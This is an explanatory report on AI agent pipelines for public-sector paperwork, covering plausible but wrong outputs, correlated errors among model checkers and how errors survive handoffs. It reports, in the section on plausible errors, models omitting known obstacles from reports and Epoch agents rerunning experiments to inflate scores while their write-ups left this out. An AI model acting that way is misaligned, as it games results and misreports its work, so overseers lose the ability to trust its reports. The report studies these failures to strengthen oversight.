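# AI agents that draft, check and act: plausible errors and the rules public institutions need

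## What are these systems, and how are public bodies using them?

An AI agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, run in a loop with tools so that it can plan a step, take it, see the result and continue. The tools might be a search engine, a case-management database, an email account or a payment system. Public institutions are starting to test several agents together on paperwork that several employees used to handle in turn. One agent writes a document or a decision, others review it, and another carries it out. This could speed up slow, repetitive work, but the agents may approve a document that reads well and is wrong, and then act on it.

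### Agents, workflows and pipelines

Agents differ from simpler automation because they work in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department, describes an agent as planning how to make progress on a task, acting with the tools available, observing the outcome, and then repeating these steps. It does not count a system without this loop as an agent. Ordinary software around the model, which the framework calls the harness, turns the model's text into actions and feeds the outcomes back in. The harness can also hold an action until a person approves it.

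A fixed workflow may also use a language model, but a programmer has set the order of the steps. For example, software extracts the text from a form, sends it to the model with a standing instruction, and files the answer. If the scan is blurred, the workflow stops or returns a poor answer. An agent given the same scan might try a different text-recognition tool, look the applicant up in a public register, or estimate the missing figure and carry on. This flexibility makes agents useful on messy files, but somebody has to read the log to find out what an agent did with a particular file, because the design alone doesn't show it.

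A pipeline is several agents working in sequence or under a coordinator, each doing part of one task. The drafter writes the output, the checker reviews it, and the executor acts on it by sending it, making a payment or updating a record. A handoff is the point where one agent's output becomes the next agent's input. Pipelines often combine the two designs, since an office can fix the order in which the agents work and still let each agent choose the steps in its own part.

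### An invented grant office

In this invented example, a ministry gives grants of up to €20,000 to community organisations. To qualify, an organisation must be a registered non-profit, have had an income below €250,000 in its last full financial year, and hold no other ministry grant for the same project. Five agents handle each application.

| Agent | What it works from | What it hands on |
|---|---|---|
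| Intake agent | The application form and its attachments | A one-page case summary |
| Eligibility agent | The case summary and the fund's rules | A recommendation to approve or refuse, with reasons |
| Drafter | The recommendation and the case summary | A decision letter |
| Checker | The letter, the recommendation and the case summary | The letter marked as passed, or a list of corrections |
| Executor | The passed letter | An email to the applicant and an updated record, which starts or blocks the payment |

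There are four handoffs, and only the intake agent opens the attachments. An office could, for instance, give the checker the attachments too, but the design above is a natural one because short summaries take less computing to process than full files. One ministry controls all five agents and can change any of them, which Reid and colleagues call singular governance. This is the easiest case to govern, because once a bank's agent or another department's agent joins the chain, no single body can inspect or correct all of it.

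### What public bodies have tried

Reports about AI agents in government often leave unclear whether a project is a demonstration, a pilot or a live system. A demonstration uses made-up or closed cases, and no decision depends on the result. A pilot handles a limited number of real cases. A live system is part of a public body's ordinary work.

One of the better-documented examples is a demonstration at the Agentic AI Lab run by ATARC, a US non-profit that brings together government, academia and industry. ATARC's *Agentic AI Lab Charter* (2026) sets the lab's scope, from first idea to proof of concept. Members voted to start with vendor proposals. These are the bids that companies send to federal agencies, and they must comply with the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) and any applicable executive orders. The charter also lists flagging irregular spending, and a media-monitoring use in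 which agents would draft press releases and social media posts.

In the proposal system that ATARC (2026) describes, a user uploads a proposal through a web page. One agent compares it with the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), another with executive orders, and a third with technical requirements such as cybersecurity and data privacy. The first two agents search stored collections of the rules by meaning instead of by keyword, so they can find a relevant clause even when the vendor has used different words. A separate program checks official sources for new orders and amendments. The main model was Claude 4.0 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since superseded several times.

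These three agents do little more than the eligibility agent in the grant office. They work in parallel in a single pass and cannot ask the vendor follow-up questions. None of them issues a decision or changes a record. In Nextgov's *Agentic AI just proved it can fix federal procurement*, the lab's two chairs, KJ Lian and Anil Chaudhry, stress that a human reviewer made every final determination.

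The test case was an $8.5 million proposal, modelled on real ones, for a data modernisation project at a fictitious agency. The most serious fault the system reported was a missing Certificate of Current Cost or Pricing Data, in which a vendor attests that its cost figures are accurate, complete and current. ATARC calls this a non-waivable requirement and an insurmountable barrier to award. A procurement lawyer would want to check that, because under the FAR's long-standing text a vendor signs the certificate after price negotiations end, not when it bids. That text also allows the head of the contracting activity to waive the underlying data requirement in exceptional cases. ATARC itself warns that the analysis may miss exceptions and waivers.

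The two accounts of the test also differ on security. ATARC lists adherence to security frameworks among the proposal's strengths, while Nextgov's commentary lists "security framework specifics" among the gaps the agents found. Both could be true if the proposal names the right frameworks but leaves out the detail. A contracting officer would have to check the proposal to find out.

The results do not support Lian and Chaudhry's claim that they got the proof they wanted rather than a demo. ATARC acknowledges that the system may flag compliant sections or miss subtle faults, but gives no rate for either error. Measuring those rates would require many proposals whose faults were already known. ATARC instead treats it as validation that two analyses reached the same critical finding, although both worked from the same proposal and the same stored rules. The system's output does not show when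 those rules were last updated. It also lacks confidence scores, which both accounts list as work still to do. Lian is a sales leader at Amazon Web Services, whose products the system runs on, and Chaudhry advises the US Department of Transportation on AI. Their interest in the result is a reason to ask for figures before following their advice to move from pilot to production, though it does not make the result false.

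Some agencies already use agents in their daily work. In December 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration announced that it was making agentic AI available to all its staff for work that includes pre-market reviews and inspections. Employees can choose whether to use the tool, and it is far from being a chain of agents that issues decisions by itself.

### Outputs that are plausible but wrong

Suppose a village library association applies to the invented ministry for €18,000 to build a wheelchair ramp. Its accounts arrive as a scan with a column of figures for each of the last two years. Income in the last full year was €214,000, which is under the limit. The intake agent copies the figure from the other column, €262,000, into the case summary. The eligibility agent applies the income rule correctly and recommends refusal. The drafter writes a courteous letter that cites the right rule,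 gives the association's income as €262,000 and explains how to appeal. The checker compares the letter with the summary and finds that they match.

This is a plausible but wrong output, one that reads as competent and consistent but contains a false fact, source, calculation or conclusion. The letter is fluent and follows the ministry's template. When people did this work, those qualities were weak but useful signs of care, since a clerk who wrote a clear letter in the proper form had usually spent some time on the file. A language model produces the same polish whether or not the facts are right. The letter is also consistent with the rest of the file, but only because every later document took its figure from the same summary. Comparing those documents would therefore not expose the mistake, so a person or an agent has to check the figure against the scan.

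An omission can do as much damage as a wrong figure. Suppose the intake agent also tried to search the ministry's register for other grants to the same project, but the register was offline. If the summary leaves out the failed search, every sentence in it may be true, but the eligibility agent receives no sign of a second grant and treats the condition as met. Such an omission is harder to catch than the fabricated citations that have turned up in official documents, because a reviewer can look up a citation.

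Recent models still leave things out in this way. OpenAI's November 2026 announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that both new models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the models' safety documentation, quotes OpenAI's summary that they "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". The word "known" suggests that the models had noticed the obstacles but did not report them.

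OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. This suggests that part of the problem lies in how an office sets up an agent. But those instructions are part of Codex, so a ministry that built its own pipeline on the same models would need to write and test its own.

The research group Epoch AI documented a more elaborate version of the same fault in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Two agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a better way of training language models. The researchers compared the results with a method from a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen. Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

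The write-ups made the work look better than it was. When progress stalled, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs, which would eventually produce a higher score by chance. Their transcripts show that both had identified this as a way to inflate the result. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for only some of the measures, and Sol's omitted them. Both write-ups described in detail methods that did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work the agents had drawn on. Owen and Bye observe that nothing in the write-ups was directly untrue, but the write-ups omitted the fact that the methods were unhelpful, already existed, or both.

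Inventing a training method is very different from assessing a grant, and the agents were working towards a score, unlike an agent writing a refusal letter. The rates of misleading reporting may therefore be very different. In both settings, though, someone has to decide whether to trust the agents' report. Epoch's researchers could compare the write-ups with the transcripts and with the human paper. The checker in the grant office receives the letter, the recommendation and the case summary, but not the application or the logs of the other agents' work.

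The risk also applies to strong models and ordinary tasks. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded AI systems on work that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, using the standards the group applies to people. The top systems, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Staff in a public office would soon become wary of output that was mostly wrong, but work that meets about two-thirds of the criteria is good enough to earn their trust and still needs checking.

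### Why it matters that the system can act

When a chatbot drafts a bad letter, the letter has no effect until somebody uses it. In the grant office, the executor sends it. The association's time to appeal starts to run, the record shows the association as ineligible, and any other system that reads the record receives the false income figure. The ministry can correct its database in a minute, but it cannot so easily restore a lost building season or a deadline that passed while the volunteers were working out what had gone wrong.

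An agent that takes the wrong column from one scan is also likely to do so with others that have the same layout, whereas a clerk who misreads one set of accounts may read the next correctly. If 100 applicants used the same accounting template, the office could send dozens of wrong letters before the first complaint arrived. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives mass emails and bulk updates as examples of where small mistakes escalate quickly.

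How soon anyone notices an error depends on the kind of work. Reid and colleagues point out that agents do best in software engineering, where a program can test the output and errors show up quickly. Legal work has no such test and needs a qualified person to judge it. Grant decisions are more like legal work. A wrong refusal comes to light only if the applicant understands the reason given, knows it is false and has the energy to object. A wrong approval may never lead to a complaint, because an organisation that has received money it was not entitled to has little reason to report it. An office that judged its pipeline by complaints would therefore undercount both kinds of mistake, especially wrong approvals.

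## If several AI agents agree, how likely are they to be right?

To catch mistakes like the wrong refusal letter, the ministry could send a letter only after two out of three agents had passed it, perhaps using models from three companies. How much this helps depends on how often the agents make the same mistake, and researchers have found that they do so far more often than they would by chance.

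### The jury theorem

The statistical case for adding checkers goes back to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. It concerns a group that votes on a question with one right and one wrong answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the theorem requires that each member have the same chance of being right, above one half, and that the members' votes be statistically independent. If both conditions hold, the majority's chance of being right rises as the group grows and approaches 100%.

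Suppose three checkers are each wrong on 10% of letters. The majority is wrong when exactly two of them err or all three do. If their errors are independent, the probability of this is 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.028, or 2.8%. If they always err on the same letters, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and the second and third checkers add nothing. The difference is larger for unanimous errors, which occur on 0.1% of letters in the first case and 10% in the second.

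Checkers that work separately aren't necessarily independent. According to the Stanford entry, people who never confer can still make the same mistakes because they have seen the same evidence, learned the same concepts or worked in the same conditions. In the grant office, three checkers that work from the intake agent's summary all receive the false income of €262,000. Language models also learn from much of the same public text.

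Adding checkers can make the majority more likely to be wrong. Suppose one accounting template is so confusing that each checker reads the wrong column 60% of the time. A majority of three independent checkers would then be wrong on 65% of those files, and a majority of nine on 73%. The checkers could still be right on 90% of all files, so their average accuracy would not reveal the problem.

Software engineers met this difficulty long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority's output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a direct test of whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether radar reflections come from a threatening object, and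 were told not to discuss the work with one another. The researchers then ran every version on one million random test cases.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more versions failed on the same test substantially more often than if their failures had been independent, and on some tests eight failed at once. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people working separately would make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that the method is back in use because language models have made extra versions cheap.

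### How many votes is a panel worth?

A standard formula from survey statistics converts a panel of n correlated voters into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two panel members. To find it, a researcher records each member's errors as a list, with a one for every case it got wrong and a zero for every other case, and then correlates the lists pair by pair. If ρ is 0, the errors are independent and every vote counts in full, whereas a panel with a ρ of 1 is worth one vote.

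The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging n independent votes divides the variance of a single vote by n, but correlated votes partly repeat one another, so the variance falls by less. Nine judges with ρ at 0.44 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 9 / 4.52, or 1.99 independent votes. As the panel grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, or about 2.3.

| Panel size | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.44 | ρ = 1 |
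|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.2 | 1 |

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since overtaken all nine. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as right if it matched the one chosen by most of 100 human annotators. The average correlation was 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. In a simulation where the judges kept their individual error patterns but voted independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time.

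All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Unanimity was still useful, because the majority was right only 63.1% of the time when at least one judge dissented.

Some of these errors are debatable, since Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people disagree. The second kind of test, RewardBench, avoids this problem because judges choose the better of two responses and each item has a fixed answer. The correlation was 0.44, which gives the 1.99 votes calculated above. The panel was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best judge. An office would need a set of cases with known answers to find out which judge was best.

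Using judges from different companies helped little. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most correlated pair. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each developer, the panel fell from 2.18 effective votes to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators on the same kinds of sentence tasks are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, so people's errors are also correlated, but less strongly.

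### Different models, same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured shared errors on a much larger scale. They used two public leaderboards that store models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Stanford's Helm had 71 models and 14,042 questions, and the leaderboard of the AI company Hugging Face had 349 models and 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers looked only at the questions both got wrong, so agreement on right answers could not inflate the result.

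When two models both answered a Helm question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so random choices would match 33% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the models matched 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random choices. These baselines assume that all the wrong options are equally plausible, which they rarely are, so some of the extra agreement comes from the questions themselves. Agents in a grant office could agree on a wrong answer for the same reason, for example when a scan has two similar columns of figures.

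Pairs of models shared more errors when they came from the same company or when both were more accurate. On Helm, a model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two. A buyer who chose this pair for variety would have got two nearly identical checkers.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five bands of ability and compared each with models from other developers in the same band. Their measure of similarity excludes the agreement two models would reach through accuracy alone.

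This similarity was also linked to how models marked one another's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers without an answer key, and all nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate when the questions were multiple choice (51% against 41%). The models are old and the evidence is a correlation, but it is a reason not to have letters checked by a model closely related to the one that drafted them.

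How much would a less similar checker help? Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for two checkers. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. If two checkers each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are uncorrelated, both accept 1.0% of them. With ρ at 0.36, both accept 4.2%. Cutting ρ to 0.26 lowers this only to 3.3%, while halving each checker's error rate and leaving ρ at 0.36 lowers it to 2.0%.

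Gorbett and colleagues measured those two correlations by testing 15 open models from five families on true and false claims. They obtained each model's verdict with probes, small classifiers that read a judgment from the model's internal activity instead of its text. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families cut the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, joint acceptance was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). An office choosing a second checker should therefore consider the checker's accuracy on the kind of files the office handles before considering who made it.

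### Errors that every model makes

Even an accurate figure for ρ doesn't show how often a whole panel fails together. Suppose three checkers each wrongly pass 10 letters out of 100, and any two of them share 2 of those errors. Those 2 letters might be the same for every pair, or each pair might share a different 2. The correlation is 0.11 either way, but a rule that required a unanimous pass would let through 2 faulty letters in the first case and none in the second.

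Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to small open models, and counted the problems that every model got wrong. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Neither voting nor software that sends each problem to the most suitable model can solve those 17, because no model has the right answer, so any such method can score at most 94.8%.

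Chen's estimate rests on only 17 cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. When all 67 models get a problem wrong, the answer key may be wrong and is worth checking. But the models in any smaller panel drawn from the 67 would all get these problems wrong too, and probably some others.

Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions, first with multiple-choice options and then without them. With options, each question was answered correctly by at least one model. Without options, every model got the same 10 questions (12.7%) wrong. Guessing may explain much of the difference, because when dozens of models choose from a short list, at least one will often pick the right answer by luck. Case summaries and decision letters have no list of options, so multiple-choice results may understate how often all the agents in an office would fail together.

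Chen also tested whether voting beats using the best model. Across all 455 trios from a pool of 15 models, the majority vote did worse on average than the trio's best member, by 10 percentage points on hard questions, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. But when Chen chose models of similar accuracy, three different models beat three separate answers from the best single model by an average of 2.7 points.

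### When agreement is good evidence

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) makes the strongest case for panels. Its four main models, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, come from different developers. Each solves a problem from scratch without seeing the others' work. In one experiment, Qwen wrote 12 candidate solutions to every problem, and Liu compared ways of choosing among them. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, Qwen's most common answer was right 36.7% of the time, and the answer chosen by having a model score the candidates was right 30.0% of the time. The candidate answer the panel favoured was right 56.7% of the time, the highest score possible with those candidates.

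On a larger set of 500 mathematics problems, all four models agreed 85% of the time, and 99.5% of those answers were right. Unanimous answers were right only 76.9% of the time on graduate-level science questions and 70.2% on a broad test of knowledge. The science figure needs some caution because the panel's overall accuracy on those questions was 36.9%, compared with 25% for guessing among four options and 84.6% for Chen's best model on questions from the same set. Something in Liu's setup may have lowered the models' scores.

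Liu gives a formula for the worst outcome, in which every model gives the same wrong answer. It starts with the chance that all M models are wrong, which depends on their average accuracy and on ρ. It multiplies this by s to the power M, where s is the chance that a model, when wrong, gives the particular wrong answer that other models also tend to give. In full, with a for average accuracy and k for 1/ρ − 1, the formula is:

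sᴹ × the product, for j from 0 to M − 1, of ((1 − a)k + j) / (k + j)

If three models have an average accuracy of 90% and ρ is 0.5, all three are wrong on 3.9% of questions, compared with 0.1% if their errors were independent. If s is 0.3, their wrong answers usually differ, and they agree on the same wrong answer on only about one question in 1,000. If s is 1, they give the same wrong answer whenever all three are wrong. Across Liu's seven tests, the formula's predictions of this rate were off by an average of 0.9 percentage points.

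This helps to reconcile Liu's results with Chen's. Chen counts every question that all the models get wrong, while Liu counts only those on which they give the same wrong answer. Without a list of options, models may all fail more often, but their wrong answers can differ, and an office can treat the disagreement as a reason to stop. If checkers can only pass or fail a letter, there is only one possible wrong answer, so checkers that are all wrong always agree and s is 1.

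The ministry could have each of the three agents read the income from the original scan and then compare their figures, instead of asking them to mark the letter as right or wrong. Matching figures would usually be better evidence than three agents approving the letter, because there are many ways to misread a number. The library association's accounts are harder, because an agent that misreads them will probably take the figure from the neighbouring column, as the intake agent did, so wrong figures could also match.

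Liu acknowledges that a vote does not beat the strongest member when the models differ greatly in ability, and Chen found the same. But using a panel doesn't require knowing in advance which model is strongest. All these results come from models that answered separately. Agents that read one another's answers may also defer to them, which would make their agreement even weaker evidence.

### What the agents' answers cannot reveal

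An office that sees only its agents' verdicts cannot notice an error they all share. The Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer for policymakers, calls this failure monoculture collapse and notes that it looks like successful corroboration. It suggests treating unanimous agreement in ambiguous or novel cases as a possible warning sign. That is sensible for unusual files, but Kohli's judges were right much more often when they agreed, so applying it as a general rule would send reviewers to the files less likely to contain errors.

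Chang and Zhang (2026) prove in *Multi-Agent Screening* that the limit is basic for agents whose outputs depend on a case only through a shared representation of it. In the grant office, that representation is the case summary. If the summary gives an association's income as €262,000, the checkers would respond identically whether the figure is correct or the intake agent misread it. No amount of data on their verdicts, and no number of extra checkers working from the summary, can distinguish the two cases.

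Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial solution that needs no answer key. An office can give each checker a claim and its opposite separately, such as "the income is below the limit" and "the income is not below the limit". If two checkers both accept both claims, they certainly share an error. But a checker with the wrong income figure will consistently reject the first claim and accept the second, so the test would not have helped the library association.

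To find what every agent missed, somebody has to judge cases that the agents did not pick out. Chang and Zhang illustrate this with an imaginary conference that receives 1,000 papers. Three AI reviewers recommend 200 of them, and human experts, who read only those, accept 120. The experts have learned that 60% of the recommendations were good, but almost nothing about the other 800 papers. The AI reviewers may have found every acceptable paper, or only 13% of them if all 800 were acceptable too.

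The overlap between the reviewers' choices narrows this range. Among the acceptable papers that the third reviewer passed over, the first reviewer alone found 30, the second alone found 30, and both found 6. If the first two reviewers' choices were independent, all three reviewers would have missed 30 × 30 / 6, or 150, acceptable papers and found 44% of the total. If the first two tend to find the same papers, the three reviewers missed more than 150 and found less than 44%.

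Without assumptions about the reviewers, the only way to estimate how many acceptable papers they missed is to have experts read a random sample of the rejected papers. The experts would need to read 192 of the 800 to get within 50 papers of the true number with 95% confidence, whether the conference uses three AI reviewers or thirty.

The grant office has a similar problem, except that its checkers flag bad letters rather than recommend good papers. If staff investigate only the flagged letters, they learn nothing about the ones that every checker passed. The office could take a random sample of passed letters and compare each with the applicant's original documents. If it found no errors in 300 letters, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all passed letters were wrong, provided that the people comparing them missed nothing.

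## How does an error survive being passed from agent to agent?

Checkers can share an error even when they never see one another's work. In a pipeline, each agent also works from the previous agent's output, which gives an error more ways to survive. Later agents may turn a wrong figure into something harder to check, such as a growth rate or a sentence of commentary. They may also have the evidence to correct the figure but still defer to the agent that supplied it.

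### From a wrong figure to an approved report

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) gives the example of a financial report on Boeing. A research agent puts the company's cost of goods sold at $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion. An analyst agent uses the wrong figure to calculate that costs rose 8.3% in a year. A writer agent turns this growth rate into a passage about "significant cost headwinds" and supply chain disruptions. A reviewer agent, which has no source documents, approves the report as well-structured analysis. On the example's own numbers, the true figure means that costs fell by about 4%.

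To check the final report, a person has to find the original figure, redo the calculation and then judge whether the explanation still makes sense. In the invented grant office example, the library association at least received a letter with its supposed income. If the office had written only that the association was too large for the fund, the volunteers would have had no number to dispute.

Singh and Pawar built this four-agent pipeline on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to measure how much harder errors become to find. They gave it 140 questions about real company filings. After the research agent finished each question, a program changed two or three of its figures, 346 in all, shifting amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. After each stage, GPT-4o audited the text for suspicious claims without seeing any source, and a simple program compared the numbers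 in the text with the correct ones.

| Text examined | Errors GPT-4o found without sources | Errors the number comparison found |
|---|---|---|
| Research agent's figures | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer's narrative | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewer's final report | 50.9% | 67.1% |

Most of the decline came when the analyst turned figures into calculations and the writer turned calculations into prose. The reviewer changed little. In the final report, neither method found 82 of the 346 errors (23.7%). The writer may have left some of these out of the text, so a checker could not have flagged them. When the researchers later ran the pipeline on another model without checks, about a third of the planted figures had disappeared by the writer's stage.

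A stronger checker catches more errors, but plausible wrong numbers are still hard to detect. When Singh and Pawar asked other models to examine the research agent's figures, Llama-3-70B caught 51.4% of the errors and Qwen3.5-397B, the best model tested, 87.0%. All the models found wrong percentages more easily than wrong dollar amounts, because a growth rate that is ten points too high often looks absurd, while a cost that is 15% too high does not. The association's false income of €262,000 is 22% too high, but a checker would have no reason to doubt it from the number alone.

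### Does it matter where the check comes?

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. They ran the pipeline on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with no checks, with one check on the finished report, and with a check at each of the three handoffs. Every check used the same number-matching program. They call the handoff checks "gates", but these checks attached a correction and let the text continue, whereas a strict gate would hold an output back until it passed.

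Without checks, 60.7% of the planted errors survived in the final report. The end check lowered that to 58.4%, and the gates lowered it to 16.2%. With the gates, 96 of 140 reports were free of planted errors, compared with 28 with the end check.

This comparison puts the end check at a disadvantage, because no agent came after it to correct the errors it flagged. Its high survival rate is therefore partly a result of the experiment's design. An office could instead hold a flagged report and send it back. In the earlier test, the number comparison still found 67.1% of the errors in the reviewer's version, so an end check could have caught many of them. An early check still avoids redoing the later steps, but the experiment does not show how much better it is than a late check that someone acts on.

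Nor does it show that one early gate is enough. The first gate caught 75.4% of the errors, the second 51.7% and the third 10.7%. To predict how many errors escape all three, Singh and Pawar multiply the escape rates:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106, or 10.6%

The prediction assumes that the three gates miss errors independently, but they mostly caught the same ones. Together they missed 23.1% of errors, more than twice the predicted share. The first gate missed about 85 errors, and the other two caught only about five of those.

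The later gates probably also helped because the analyst apparently often kept a figure despite the attached correction, and the second gate flagged it again. Although the first gate flagged three-quarters of the errors, 70.2% of all the planted figures still appeared in the analyst's text. By the writer's stage this had fallen to 24.6%, compared with 65.9% in the pipeline without checks. Singh and Pawar advise offices to pay for the first gate before the others, but they never tested a pipeline with only that gate.

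In 87 of the 266 cases that the gates caught, the wrong figure was removed but the right one never replaced it. The researchers attribute the gates' lower quality score, 3.93 out of 5 compared with 4.44 for the end check, to these gaps. The scoring model rated only each report's internal consistency, so a smooth report built on a false figure could score higher than an accurate one with a gap in it. A ministry that graded its letters in the same way would wrongly favour the end check.

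The gates also had the advantage that the researchers already knew the right numbers, which a public office would not. In the grant office, a gate after the intake agent would have to read the income from the scanned accounts, which is the step that the intake agent got wrong.

Errors do not always grow along a chain. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, ran 500 chains of GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-70B on ten subjects. In chains of three agents, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last, on a scale from 0 to 1. The later agents removed unsupported material, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. This result is more encouraging, perhaps because each agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers, and because the questions concerned general knowledge. A model can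 use its training to correct a false statement about photosynthesis, but that training included nothing about a village association's accounts.

### When an agent gives up a right answer

The obvious remedy is to give the checker the original accounts as well as the letter. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar arrangement. One agent drafted an answer, and a second received the draft and all the evidence it needed to answer alone. The study used four sets of question-answering tasks and one of writing database queries, with five models in the second role, including GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.6.

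The researchers found 2,667 cases in which the second agent answered correctly when it had the evidence but no draft. When it also saw the draft, it answered wrongly in 297 of them, or 11.1%. For the worst combination of model and task, the figure was 32%. They examined 82 of these switches, and in 77 the agent had adopted the draft's wrong answer. This is conformity bias, a model's tendency to adopt the answer that other agents have given.

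To confirm that the drafts caused the switches, Gong and colleagues rewrote some drafts to reach the opposite conclusion and left the second agent's evidence unchanged. In all 11 combinations of model and task tested, accuracy fell when they made a right conclusion wrong and rose when they corrected a wrong one.

Several natural precautions did little. Describing the draft as unverified tool output instead of a teammate's work made no measurable difference, and neither did telling the agent to prioritize the evidence. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped some models slightly and made others worse. In the reasoning that the researchers read, the agents cited the relevant evidence and then adopted the wrong answer anyway. An official who sees the right page of the accounts cited in a checker's log therefore cannot assume that the checker relied on it.

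The drafts often helped when the second agent would have failed alone, and across all the tasks the gains and losses were nearly equal. Removing wrong drafts raised accuracy by 2 to 11 points, depending on the task, but removing right ones lowered it by 21 to 25 points. An office therefore gains from withholding drafts only if it can tell fairly reliably which ones are wrong.

A ministry could avoid this by having the checker read the income from the scan before it sees the letter. Reid and colleagues similarly recommend that agents in a group not see each other's answers until each has given its first response. But when Gong and colleagues had the second agent answer before showing it the draft, it still switched to the wrong answer. So the ministry would have to keep the checker's first reading unchanged, and ordinary software could compare it with the figure in the letter and stop the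 file if the two differed.

These experiments used short questions with definite answers and supplied exactly the right evidence. In an office, a checker that has to find the relevant page in a long file might defer more often or less often.

### How agreement builds up

Deference can also spoil a discussion among agents with equal roles. In a debate, several models answer a question, read one another's reasoning and answer again, and a majority vote on their final answers decides the result. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, ran debates among three agents, using ten combinations of the small models GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. On common-sense questions, all ten groups did worse after two rounds of debate than they would have by voting on their first answers. On a broad test of knowledge, seven of the ten did worse, and one group's accuracy fell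 from 40% to 28%. On school mathematics, six of the ten improved.

An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Wynn and colleagues told the models they would earn a payoff for each correct answer, but this did not significantly reduce how often they abandoned right answers. The largest losses came in groups that included Mistral, the weakest model. The scores of groups of three GPT-4o-mini agents changed by less than one point on every test, so the results are better evidence about weak models in a debate than about debate in general.

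Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, describe the spread of a false claim with a model much like those for infectious disease. Suppose an agent that reads one colleague's false claim adopts it with probability β. If it reads k colleagues who all repeat the claim, the probability becomes:

1 − (1 − β)ᵏ

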